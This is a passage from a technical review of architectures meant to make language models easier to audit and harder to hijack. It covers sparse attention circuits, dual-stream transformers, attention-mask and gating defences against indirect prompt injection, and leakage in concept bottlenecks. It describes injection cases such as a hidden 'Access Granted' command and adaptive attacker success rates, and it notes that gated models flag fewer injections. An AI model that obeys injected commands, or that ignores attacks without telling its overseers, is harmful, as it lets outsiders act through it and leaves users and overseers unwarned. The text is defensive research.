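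Some of the closed links probably had little effect on the model's output. Heads in ordinary GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token, which researchers usually interpret as a default for when a head finds no useful information in the other tokens. In the sparse model, this pattern almost vanishes from layer 5 onwards. Because the gate acts after the softmax, a head can close all of its links instead.

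### What it costs

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by saying that the models keep their original loss. The researchers set the target losses a little above the starting ones. GPT-2 went from 3.48 to 3.501, against a target of 3.50, and OLMo went from 2.24 to 2.287, against a target of 2.29. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, lowering a dense model's loss by the same amounts would take about 13% more training compute for GPT-2 and about 50% more for OLMo.

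That is still much less compute than weight-sparse training needs. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, on a single H100 chip. The sparse OLMo also scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks. The Llama test is useful because average loss can hide damage to long-range reading. In this test, the models had to retrieve a detail buried in a long text. The sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922 on the two tasks, and a dense version with the same extra training scored 0.918 and 0.925.

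### Whether the circuits get simpler

To find circuits, the researchers compared pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a date range with an end year later than the start year, and the second prompt changes the start year. Swapping in a component's activity from the second prompt shows how much the answer depends on that component. The researchers ranked heads and links by this effect, kept the most important ones and froze the rest. They counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

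Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. On a copying task, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The remaining heads had cleaner attention patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

Head counts are better evidence than link counts of how the model organises its work. Sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links than the original, so a circuit with 97 times fewer is not very surprising. Its circuits actually use a larger share of the available links than the original's do. The same problem arose with Zhang's pruned image classifiers. The number of heads in the model stays the same, so a drop in the number a circuit needs is more informative, although several heads in the sparse GPT-2 do almost nothing on any given text. The doubts about whether pruned circuits in weight-sparse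 models are faithful apply here too.

A second study used attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model influence one another as it produces an answer. To build one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement for the feed-forward blocks that expresses each block's output as a sum of a few features. A feature might respond to words about size, for example. Attention heads carry any influence between features at different positions. In a dense model, dozens of heads may carry the influence between two features, which makes it hard to say why they are connected.

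In ten such graphs, the sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense one to account for 90% of an average connection, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The analysis could skip every closed link, so each graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. All five read directly from "large" and wrote to the last position. Features for "opposite" and "large" made them attend to "large".

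I find this study more persuasive because it addresses a practical problem that people who draw these graphs already face. But it covers only GPT-2, because training a transcoder for OLMo would have cost too much. The transcoder also only approximates the feed-forward blocks.

An explanation of the sparse model applies only to that model, because it is not a simplified map of the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 and found that 40% to 50% were the same. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads matched at random. They regard these differences as expected, because the training is meant to make the model reorganise its computation.

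### Sparse attention designed for speed

Several large models already use sparse attention, but to save computation rather than to make oversight easier. With full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *LiteTopK* (2026) explains that full attention now takes too much computation because context windows have reached a million tokens. Its main example is a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its V3.2 and V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the attention heads then read only from those with the highest scores, usually 2,048 tokens for each position.

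On a text of a million tokens, this leaves about 0.4% of the causal links open, almost the same share as in the sparse OLMo. But each position still reads from 2,048 others in every layer, compared with about one per head in the sparse OLMo. A prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens loses no links. All the heads at a position also share one selection, so the list of selected tokens does not show which head used which token.

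Draye and colleagues object mainly to the fixed number. A head may need one token in one sentence and thirty in the next, and a method that always selects the same number cannot reflect this. The training also has a different aim. *IndexCache* (2026) describes a first phase in which the indexer learns to imitate the model's full attention. This teaches it to predict which tokens a dense model would have read, but nothing rewards needing fewer. The indexer also has to score the entire preceding text for every position, as *ADIndex* (2026) points out, so a token that no head reads can still affect which others are selected.

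Older methods limit each position's attention to a window of nearby tokens or to a regular pattern. These methods cut links in short texts, but an engineer chooses beforehand which links to keep, so the remaining links don't show which tokens the model treats as relevant.

### Two streams and separated heads

Sparse attention doesn't change the residual stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* describes small models that split it into two vectors at each position, a token stream and a context stream. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the feed-forward blocks write to it. Queries, keys and the inputs to feed-forward blocks are computed from the sum of the two streams, but the values that heads copy between positions come from the token stream alone.

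Therefore, what a feed-forward block computes at one position can't be copied directly to another and can only influence where the heads attend. A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original embeddings and sends the output of attention to the context stream, so heads can copy only the raw tokens. In the earlier example of a summary that relays information from a web page, the summary could no longer pass on that information except by attracting more or less attention from later positions. That channel is much narrower, but a model could still learn to use it.

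The design also divides each stream into one channel per head and limits how the channels mix. With dense mixing, any number in one channel can affect any number in another, as in an ordinary transformer. With independent mixing, each head works only on its own channel. The recommended setting, called Kronecker mixing, lets a head add in another head's entire channel, multiplied by a single number:

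y_k = Σ_h W_kh x_h

Here x_h is the channel of head h, and W_kh controls how much of it goes to head k. With six heads, W is a table of 36 numbers that a person can read to see which heads pass information to each other, though not what that information is. In the trained model, many heads took input from the same head, and the strongest weights rose from about 1 in the first layer to about 3.5 in the last.

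The paper ranks Kronecker mixing as more expressive than independent mixing, which is not quite right, because only independent mixing lets a head rearrange the numbers inside its own channel. Queries and keys also stay dense in every setting, so even "fully independent" heads use one another's channels to compute their attention patterns.

### The price of separation

The models have 23 or 29 million parameters (the paper gives both figures) and were trained on children's school materials. Compared with dense mixing, Kronecker mixing in the attention layers raised the loss by 2.5%, and fully independent heads raised it by 8%. But the dense baseline already had two streams, so these figures exclude the effect of using two streams instead of one. A single-stream version of the Kronecker model did about 3% better than the two-stream version.

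A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), compares frozen-stream models with a standard transformer. The models were trained on simple children's stories. Freezing the token stream raised loss by only 1.6%, and separating the heads caused most of the remaining increase. The compute figures below again use Kaplan and colleagues' curve.

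| Restriction | Compared with | Increase in loss | Compute needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker mixing in attention | Dense two-stream model | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| Fully independent heads | Dense two-stream model | 8% | 4.7 times |
| Frozen token stream, independent attention | Standard transformer | 5.2% | 2.8 times |
| Frozen token stream, fully independent heads | Standard transformer | 16% | about 20 times |

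These conversions are very rough, because the curve comes from larger models trained on ordinary text. They probably overstate how much separation itself hurts performance, since restricting the mixing also removes parameters. The most restricted model in the companion paper has 13.4 million parameters, compared with 22.2 million in the standard transformer, so part of the 16% comes from its smaller size. Still, the 8% in the first paper's abstract is a poor guide to how much full separation hurts performance relative to the models people use.

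### Whether the separated parts do separate jobs

Setting the token stream to zero in a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and doing the same to the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The model clearly uses both, but almost any model would perform worse without part of its state. Another test multiplied the attention scores by 16, which forces each head to attend almost entirely to a single token. With Kronecker mixing, the loss rose by only 16%. The paper presents this as evidence that the model has learned discrete procedures that do not depend on blending many tokens. But the loss rose by 20% in the dense baseline and by 27% with independent heads, so separating the heads can't be the main reason for this robustness.

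Kerce and Fox also looked for heads that link a pronoun to the right noun. On a test with only 29 pronouns, the best head in their preferred model, which has independent attention but shared feed-forward blocks, was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the standard transformer. But the preferred model's best heads were in two neighbouring layers, which would make them somewhat easier to find.

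Their most direct test of separation used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should mean the key whether the key comes first or second. They switched off the heads that respond most to word order. If the two functions are separate, attention should still favour the noun that makes sense. That preference fell by 0.158 standard deviations in the preferred model, 0.298 in the standard transformer and 0.672 in the most separated model, the worst result of the three. The abstract contrasts 0.158 with 0.672, which makes the advantage over ordinary models look larger than it was.

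The preferred model also began with only a slight preference for the sensible noun. Turning the heads off removed most of it, reducing the difference in attention weight between the sensible noun and the other from 0.0058 to 0.0008. After the same treatment, the most separated model still had a difference of 0.0068, more than the preferred model started with. On this evidence, separating heads does not reliably separate their functions.

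### Use for oversight

Draye and colleagues hope that sparse attention will make language models easier to audit, though they caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. A monitor could use the open links as a record of what each head read, and flag an answer that drew on a passage the model had no reason to use. This looks feasible for a short text. In a long one, the monitor would have to trace information passed through many layers, and even then the links would show where the information came from but not what the model did with it. The two-stream design is less useful to a monitor at present, because its main readable product is a table of connections between heads that stays the same whatever the model is doing.

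The two projects measured circuit size, loss and the effect of removing parts. Neither tested whether a person or a monitor catches more misbehaviour with the restriction than without it. Barez, Draye and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods partly by whether people can understand the explanations and use them, for example to debug a model. A more relevant experiment would be to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, make a sparse version, and give two groups of auditors, one for each version, the same amount of time to find the behaviour.

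Such an experiment would also have to check that the planted behaviour survives the extra training. The loss target constrains only an average, and a behaviour that appears in one text out of a million barely affects it. The team adds a second penalty that keeps the sparse model's predictions close to the original's, but this too is an average over ordinary text. Sparsifying a model could therefore weaken or alter the kind of rare behaviour that an auditor is looking for, so failing to find it in the sparse version would not show that the original lacks it.

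A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse version itself. This is far more realistic than deploying a weight-sparse model, because the loss increases by only 1% or 2%. The sparse version would first need to work on much longer texts, and Draye and colleagues describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

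## Blocking untrusted text from reaching the model's decisions

An ordinary language model reads its instructions and the documents it works on as one sequence of tokens, using the same attention heads for both. Many models now act as agents, which read web pages, emails and files and then call tools, programs that can send a message or make a payment. If an attacker writes a command into a web page, the model may therefore carry it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main points of a bill, where the page summarising the bill contains an invisible instruction to end the reply with "Access Granted".

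Developers have mostly trained models to ignore commands in untrusted text, which works best against the attacks they anticipated. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained this way, followed 5% of a standard set of injected commands. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained another model to write injections against it, and the figure rose to 82%. A mask that blocks the attention links from the untrusted text would not depend on how the attacker worded the command.

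### What non-interference requires

The idea of non-interference comes from computer security research of the early 1980s, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts it to AI agents. Let s be the trusted text, u the untrusted text, and D(s, u) the model's decision, such as whether to make a payment. Non-interference means that

D(s, u) = D(s, u′) for every s, u and u′

Since testing can't cover every possible document, this has to follow from the absence of any route between u and D.

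A developer can use the definition to protect instructions, by making sure that untrusted text has no effect on trusted decisions, or to protect secrets, by making sure that secret text has no effect on anything an outsider can see. These goals require blocking information in opposite directions, so a rule that achieves one does not achieve the other.

An attention mask can completely block an attention head from reading a piece of text. Suppose a head gives the user's request a score of 1 and the web page a score of 3. Softmax turns these into weights of about 12% and 88%. If a mask replaces the page's score with minus infinity, the page's term becomes e^(−∞) = 0 and the request gets 100% of the weight, whatever score the page would have had. The mask also removes the page from the total that the softmax divides by, whereas the gates of Draye and colleagues leave it in.

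### How information arrives in two steps

A numerical example of the leak through a summary, described earlier, has three positions in order: a web page, a note the model wrote about it, and an answer. The mask stops the answer from reading the page but lets the note read the page and the answer read the note. For simplicity, each position holds a single number. In each layer, one head takes the plain average of the numbers each position may read, including its own, and adds the result to that position's number. The page starts at 8 if it recommends a payment and at −8 if it advises against one.

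| | Page | Note | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 32 | 14 | 2 |

In layer 1, the note's value becomes 4, the average of 8 and 0. In layer 2, the answer's value becomes 2, the average of the note's 4 and the answer's initial 0. If the page had started at −8, the answer would have ended at −2, so the page determines the sign of the answer.

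To guarantee that untrusted text cannot influence a decision, the developer needs a set of protected positions that includes the decision and contains no untrusted text. In every layer and every head, a protected position may read only from protected positions. Each protected position initially depends only on its own trusted token. No layer can then introduce influence from the untrusted text, because heads bring in only protected values and feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. In terms of the route count that Lei and colleagues penalise, the number of routes from the untrusted text to the decision must be exactly zero.

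*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) proves that untrusted text can be kept from affecting a model's decisions in the simplest case, where no position outside a marked passage may read anything inside it. The proof requires blocking every channel between positions, including any besides attention. Some newer models also carry a running state from each token to the next, so the software has to recompute that state as if the passage were absent. The passage's length can also reveal information, because it shifts the positions of everything that follows. The guarantee therefore covers only replacing the passage with another of the same length, unless the application pads every passage to a fixed size.

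Russinovich tested the mask on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Swapping the masked passage for another of the same length left every activation outside it bit-for-bit identical. In the largest model, a mixture of experts, the activations matched only when the software ran all the experts instead of routing tokens to a few. A model could recall all eight facts that appeared only in the passage without the mask, and none of them with it. Such a mask suits text that the model should never use, but not a web page that an assistant has to summarise. Researchers also place masks between a question and its answer to make the answer depend on the written reasoning.

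### A trust rule that points the wrong way

Gupta's design from August 2025, Contextual Integrity Verification, gives every token a trust level according to its source. System instructions, which come from the developer, get 100, the user 80 and web content 20, with tools and documents in between. A cryptographic signature prevents text from forging its own label. The mask then follows this rule, where position i reads from position j and T is the trust level:

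score(i, j) = −∞ if T(i) < T(j)

The model therefore can't use the system instructions when it processes a web page, but it can use an earlier web page when it processes a user's message. This protects secrets, and ordering the levels also stops them from leaking along the two-step path. Each permitted link passes information only to a position with at least as much trust as its source, so no chain of links can pass a secret to a less trusted position.

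Gupta's theorem covers the opposite case. It states that lower-trust text can't affect the internal state at a higher-trust position, which is what protecting instructions requires. The proof relies on the mask giving such links zero weight, but the printed rule leaves them open. The paper prints the rule twice in the same direction, so this is unlikely to be a typo.

Reversing the rule would still not protect the answer. Generated tokens take the lowest trust level in the text so far, so an answer that follows a web page has a level of 20. Under the reversed rule, it could attend to the page and be influenced by it, while the printed rule would keep it from attending to the user's request. The theorem would protect the internal states of the system instructions, but these instructions normally come first, so the causal mask already prevents them from attending to the page.

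Gupta reports that none of 346 attacks succeeded, compared with about half on the undefended model. On ten harmless tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched the original model's, and the average response took 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4. The token match is hard to reconcile with the printed rule, because hiding the developer's and user's instructions from the answer should change far more than 7% of the tokens, at least on tasks that mix trust levels. Gupta also describes replacing 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 decoder layers, but a guarantee of this kind fails if even one layer leaves the links open. All the attacks came from fixed collections, so the 0% success rate doesn't show how well the design would resist an attacker who had studied it.

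### A large penalty instead of a closed link

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) presents a promising design for protecting instructions. The application sorts tokens into four groups: system instructions, the model's own output, user input and untrusted data. The model adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on which group is reading and which is being read. The numbers for the model's output reading untrusted data and for user input reading untrusted data start training at large negative values. The penalty on user input is meant to weaken the indirect path from untrusted data through the user's tokens to the model's output.

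In some applications, untrusted text can still reach the answer indirectly. System instructions are allowed to receive information from any text, because they normally come before the untrusted data. If an application inserts a system reminder after a web page, information can pass from the page to the reminder and then to the answer.

Unlike a mask, a penalty also weakens a link without closing it. Subtracting 10 from a score multiplies its term in the softmax by about 0.000045. An attacker who finds text that raises the score by 10 cancels the penalty. A finite penalty therefore doesn't provide non-interference, although Zhang and colleagues call their design an architectural guarantee.

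Its measured results are nonetheless strong. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, with the middle column giving those for a model fine-tuned on the same examples without the new components.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.62% | 0% |
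| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.33% | 0% |

Fine-tuning alone achieves most of the reduction, and the new components help mainly on unfamiliar attacks. The DataSentinel percentages are consistent with a test of only 58 attacks, which would make 8.62% five successes. The team also ran two attacks that use the model's weights to search for effective text. The first succeeded 1.44% of the time against the full defense and 3.19% against fine-tuning alone, and the second succeeded 1.56% and 19.69% of the time. When the researchers switched off the penalties in the finished model, attack success on SEP rose to 72%, more than twice the undefended rate, which suggests that the finished model's protection depends almost entirely on the penalties.

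On ordinary requests, an AI judge preferred the defended model's answers over the original model's in 48.8% of comparisons for Llama, 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral-7B, where 50% means equal quality. This comparison doesn't test whether the model can still use an untrusted document. In the training data and the matching SEP test, only the injected command is labeled untrusted, while the document around it counts as user input. A real application could rarely identify the injected command, so it would have to label the whole document untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design would then suppress the legitimate content along with the command.

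### Letting each head choose what to read

Shilov and colleagues, in October 2026, tried to keep untrusted text readable by treating each attention head separately. Their design, Heads of Security, sorts tokens into trusted text, untrusted text and formatting tokens. Each head has a learned gate g for every pairing of these groups, and the gate changes the attention score before the softmax:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + log σ(g)

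Adding log σ(g) multiplies the link's term in the softmax by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. After training, most heads attend less to the untrusted text, but a minority attend more. Because σ(g) never reaches zero, the gates never block a link completely.

The researchers also tried turning down untrusted text by the same amount in every head instead. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections hidden in the tool outputs.

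| Weight on untrusted text, before the softmax rescales it | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| Multiplied by 0.24 in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| Multiplied by 0.09 in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.04 in every head | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

Moderately reducing the influence of untrusted text improves both security and task completion, since a model that ignores injections finishes more of its real tasks. Stronger suppression stops nearly every attack but also keeps the model from completing most of its tasks. The learned gates largely avoid this trade-off on AgentDojo. They did less well on AgentDyn, a set of shopping, coding and daily-life tasks, where attack success fell from 38.2% to 0.9% but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell,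 from 58.3% to 41.7%.

How well the gates resist attacks that adapt to them depends on how much the attacker knows. Shilov and colleagues trained attacker models that see only the target's responses. With GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting, the best of these succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against a version trained with the SecAlign method, and 10% against the gates. At the low setting, one attacker reached 36% against the gates. Against the gates, an attacker with full access to the model needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate, but with its full budget it still succeeded on 90% of the tasks in one test.

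The gates also changed how often the model reported attacks. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11% of them, and the gated model only 3%. When the researchers kept only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model flagged 28%. A model that ignores an attack without reporting it is safer than one that obeys it, but it also gives overseers less warning that someone is attacking.

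### Marking untrusted text without blocking it

ASIDE leaves every attention link open. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change only how data tokens enter the model. They rotate each data token's embedding by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Rotating the vectors for some text but not the rest makes the word "send" in a user's request start as a different vector from the same word in an email. The application decides which text to rotate, so an attacker can't fake the marking by typing special symbols. The models were then fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

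Across six models, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections in ordinary text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set in code. On two versions of a test with a simple injected command, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected words ordinary instruction embeddings and left everything else the same. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

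The rotation's effect on usefulness varied. An AI judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 86.6% of the time with the rotation and 89.3% without it. In a separate test of how often models carry out instructions, Llama's score fell from 70.3% to 63.0% and Mistral 7B's from 45.0% to 25.3%. Those tests used single exchanges without tools. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, mostly because it described tool calls without making them. Three researchers worked on both papers, and they tried several versions before choosing this one, so a careless adaptation is an unlikely explanation. But the result comes from one model, which had already learned to use tools before the rotation.

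ASIDE shows that a model can encode where text came from and still follow instructions injected into the data. A simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the model's first layer, yet many injections still worked.

### Whether the separation can be complete

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar argued in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no defence inside an ordinary transformer can guarantee perfect protection. Their most intuitive point, a remark in one of the proofs, is that if no position involved in a decision ever attends to the untrusted text, the model cannot base its output on that text and is therefore useless for the task.

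This part of the argument follows directly from the definition of non-interference. Suppose a web page contains one of ten equally likely account numbers and the user asks which one. An answer that is the same for every page will be right one time in ten. But the argument applies to each output separately, so the decision to send money doesn't have to depend on the page just because the account number in a reply does.

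Their main theorem concerns a weaker property, which they call semantic-faithful control. It requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about matters such as refusals and tool use. The theorem has three parts. The first concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal vectors whether text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

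error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The second part is that the positions where the model makes decisions also take in untrusted text. The third is that people can phrase the same meaning in infinitely many ways, but training covers only finitely many. Pant and colleagues conclude that training can't guarantee the right behaviour on all of them.

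The theorem correctly shows that training examples alone can't guarantee that a model makes the same decision for every wording of a page. But the last step of the proof goes further, from the lack of a guarantee to the model actually making a different decision. That doesn't follow, because a model that refuses every tool call treats all wordings alike, even if it reads every word of the page. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every model without such a guarantee has a weakness.

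The first part assumes that trusted and untrusted vectors overlap deep inside the model. ASIDE's rotation largely removes the overlap at the start, and Pant and colleagues cite it as an example of the separation they recommend. But injections still work against ASIDE, so better labels alone don't solve the problem. The theorem also doesn't cover models with hard masks or systems in which separate software approves actions.

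A more basic problem is that their property doesn't match prompt injection very well. A plainly worded command to send money has a different meaning from a harmless product review, so the property allows the model to treat them differently. A model that obeyed every injected command, however it was worded, could still fully satisfy it. To rule this out, the developer would have to define injected commands as having no relevant meaning, which assumes someone can already tell which passages are commands.

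*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reports another negative result, for filters that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. The result applies to filters that leave safe prompts unchanged and whose output changes gradually as the prompt does. It does not cover masks that close links inside the model.

### What partial separation still buys

The argument about usefulness applies to each output separately, so developers can protect the decisions that matter most and let untrusted text influence the rest. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, lets a product review determine what the agent types but prevents it from changing which operation the agent performs or where the text goes.

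*Twin Agent* (2026) uses two agents. One reads untrusted material and sends short, limited hints to the other, which takes the actions. Limiting the size of each hint limits what an attacker can achieve. If a hint can be only one of eight options and everything else stays fixed, the attacker can choose among at most eight behaviours, and a developer could check each of them. But this limit weakens quickly as the number of hints grows. Twenty such hints allow 8²⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion.

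*Trident* (2026) sets explicit budgets for how far untrusted content may steer an agent's plan. With the budgets at zero, every input from an attacker produces the same observable sequence of steps. This is non-interference for the plan, though untrusted text can still affect the contents of sealed messages that the planning process never reads. The proof assumes that the user's responses to review requests don't change, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tricks the user into approving something. It also assumes that the software keeps the contexts separate and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. Engineers can check these conditions without understanding the model's internal computation.

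Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from outside, such as the steps for installing a program. Masks cannot determine which of these instructions the user would approve. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves a limit for such cases. Suppose a landlord emails new bank details for the rent, and an attacker could send an email that looks exactly the same to the agent. If the agent pays with probability p, it pays the attacker with probability p when the email is fake and fails to pay the landlord with probability 1 − p when it is real. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. The agent can do better only with information that distinguishes the two cases, such as confirmation from the landlord by phone.

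## Forcing predictions through named concepts

Attention masks control which text can affect a decision, but not how the model uses that text. A concept bottleneck restricts this use by making the model score a list of named concepts and predict from those scores alone. An overseer can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. Most experiments so far have used image classifiers, and they show that the scores can easily carry other information too.

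### Reading and editing the scores

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the design as two functions, one applied to the result of the other:

prediction = f(g(x))

The first function, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into a score for each concept. The second, f, turns the scores into a prediction, such as how severe a patient's arthritis is. Suppose g gives 0.1 for bone spurs and 0.9 for a narrowed joint, and f is

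severity = 0.5 + 2 × spurs + 1 × narrowing

The model then predicts a severity of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6. A radiologist who notices a spur that the model missed can change its score from 0.1 to 1, which raises the prediction to 3.4. Researchers call such an edit an intervention. It requires no retraining, and it also tests whether the model uses the concept, since editing a score that f ignores would not change the prediction.

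Developers can train the two functions in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, developers train g first, and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once, balancing concept errors against errors on the final task. In the 2020 experiments, all three had about the same task error as ordinary networks.

### How a yes-or-no score says more than yes or no

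A concept such as "has black wings" is either true or false, but its score is a real number, and f can respond to the exact value. Suppose a model has to tell ravens from crows, which match on every concept in the list. Given only the true concept values, f can do no better than guess, which gives a task loss of 0.69.

Joint training can get around this. If g learns to score black wings at 0.99 for ravens and 0.93 for crows, both scores still count as "yes", and anyone checking the concepts would mark them as correct. The second function can then compute 100 × (score − 0.96), which is 3 for a raven and −3 for a crow. The sign identifies the species, and the size makes the function about 95% confident in the right bird. Joint training favors this solution because it lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.05 while raising the concept loss by only 0.04.

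The overseer sees "black wings: yes" and doesn't know that the score also identifies the species. Even a correct edit can make the prediction wrong. If the overseer confirms that a crow has black wings by setting the score to exactly 1, f computes 100 × 0.04 = 4 and assigns a 98% probability to the bird being a raven.

Independent training largely prevents this, because f is trained only on zeros and ones, and nothing in that training teaches it to treat 0.93 and 0.99 differently. Another option is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Either method limits the model to roughly the information in the concept list.

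In some recent image models, the names in the list hardly matter. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) examined designs in which both functions are plain matrix multiplications. Two matrices applied in a row are equivalent to one, so f can undo g and work from the original image features. It can do this completely only if the list has at least as many independent concepts as the image features have dimensions, but long machine-written lists can come close. Their models scored above 85% on a set of 100 image classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, and did equally well with terms from Roman law.

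Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step inside g, which stops the two matrices from merging and makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. However, a score can still carry extra information in its decimals. They also suggest testing every concept model with a list of nonsense concepts, which takes little effort and would expose the worst cases.

### Measuring the leak

Leakage has a definition in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. A score leaks information about the task if

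I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

In the bird example, the true concept gives no information about the species, while the score gives nearly one bit. A score can also leak information about a different concept, which the same comparison measures. These quantities are hard to compute for real networks, so researchers estimate them.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose properties of an image that were not on the concept list. For each property, they trained one small classifier to predict it from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from the labels plus the model's internal scores. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the property, H(N), that the scores remove:

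leakage = (H(N | labels) − H(N | labels, scores)) / H(N)

A result of zero means that the scores reveal nothing beyond the labels.

They argue that standard training requires each score to predict its concept, but not to predict only that concept. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective. Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls every "yes" score towards 3 and every "no" score towards −3, and adds random noise that blurs any remaining differences. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck with the strictest version of this remedy.

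| Image set | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strictest remedy | Task accuracy, standard bottleneck | Task accuracy, strictest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
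| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest case is Shapes3D, where the task is to name an object's shape but the listed concepts are its colour and size, which don't indicate shape. The standard model still named the shape correctly every time, so its colour and size scores must have contained information about shape. Closing this leak reduced accuracy to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The standard model's scores also retained information about the object's orientation, which the task didn't need.

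Almudévar and colleagues deliberately chose concepts for these two synthetic sets that barely relate to the task, so the results show how much can leak but not how much usually does. The remedy also worked much better on these sets than on photographs. It hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and they acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult for varied images. The claim that standard training does not enforce a bottleneck is well supported, but nobody has yet shown how to enforce one on realistic data without rounding the scores.

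### When the concept list is incomplete

No practical list of concepts covers everything a hard task requires. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore argues that some leakage is necessary, and that it is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that an edit changes. The proposed training method adds a second task loss, computed after replacing every concept score with its true value and leaving everything else unchanged. This trains f to rely on the concepts where they are available and to use the extra information only for the rest.

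The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and kept only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model trained independently, with little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons beside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate. It also identified more birds as the researcher corrected more concepts, which did not happen in a similar model without the extra loss.

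To check whether the leaky model used concepts in the same way as the non-leaky model, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost the same as the 4.5 that matched between two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. The unlabelled neurons add about 26 percentage points of accuracy, so they must determine the prediction for many birds.

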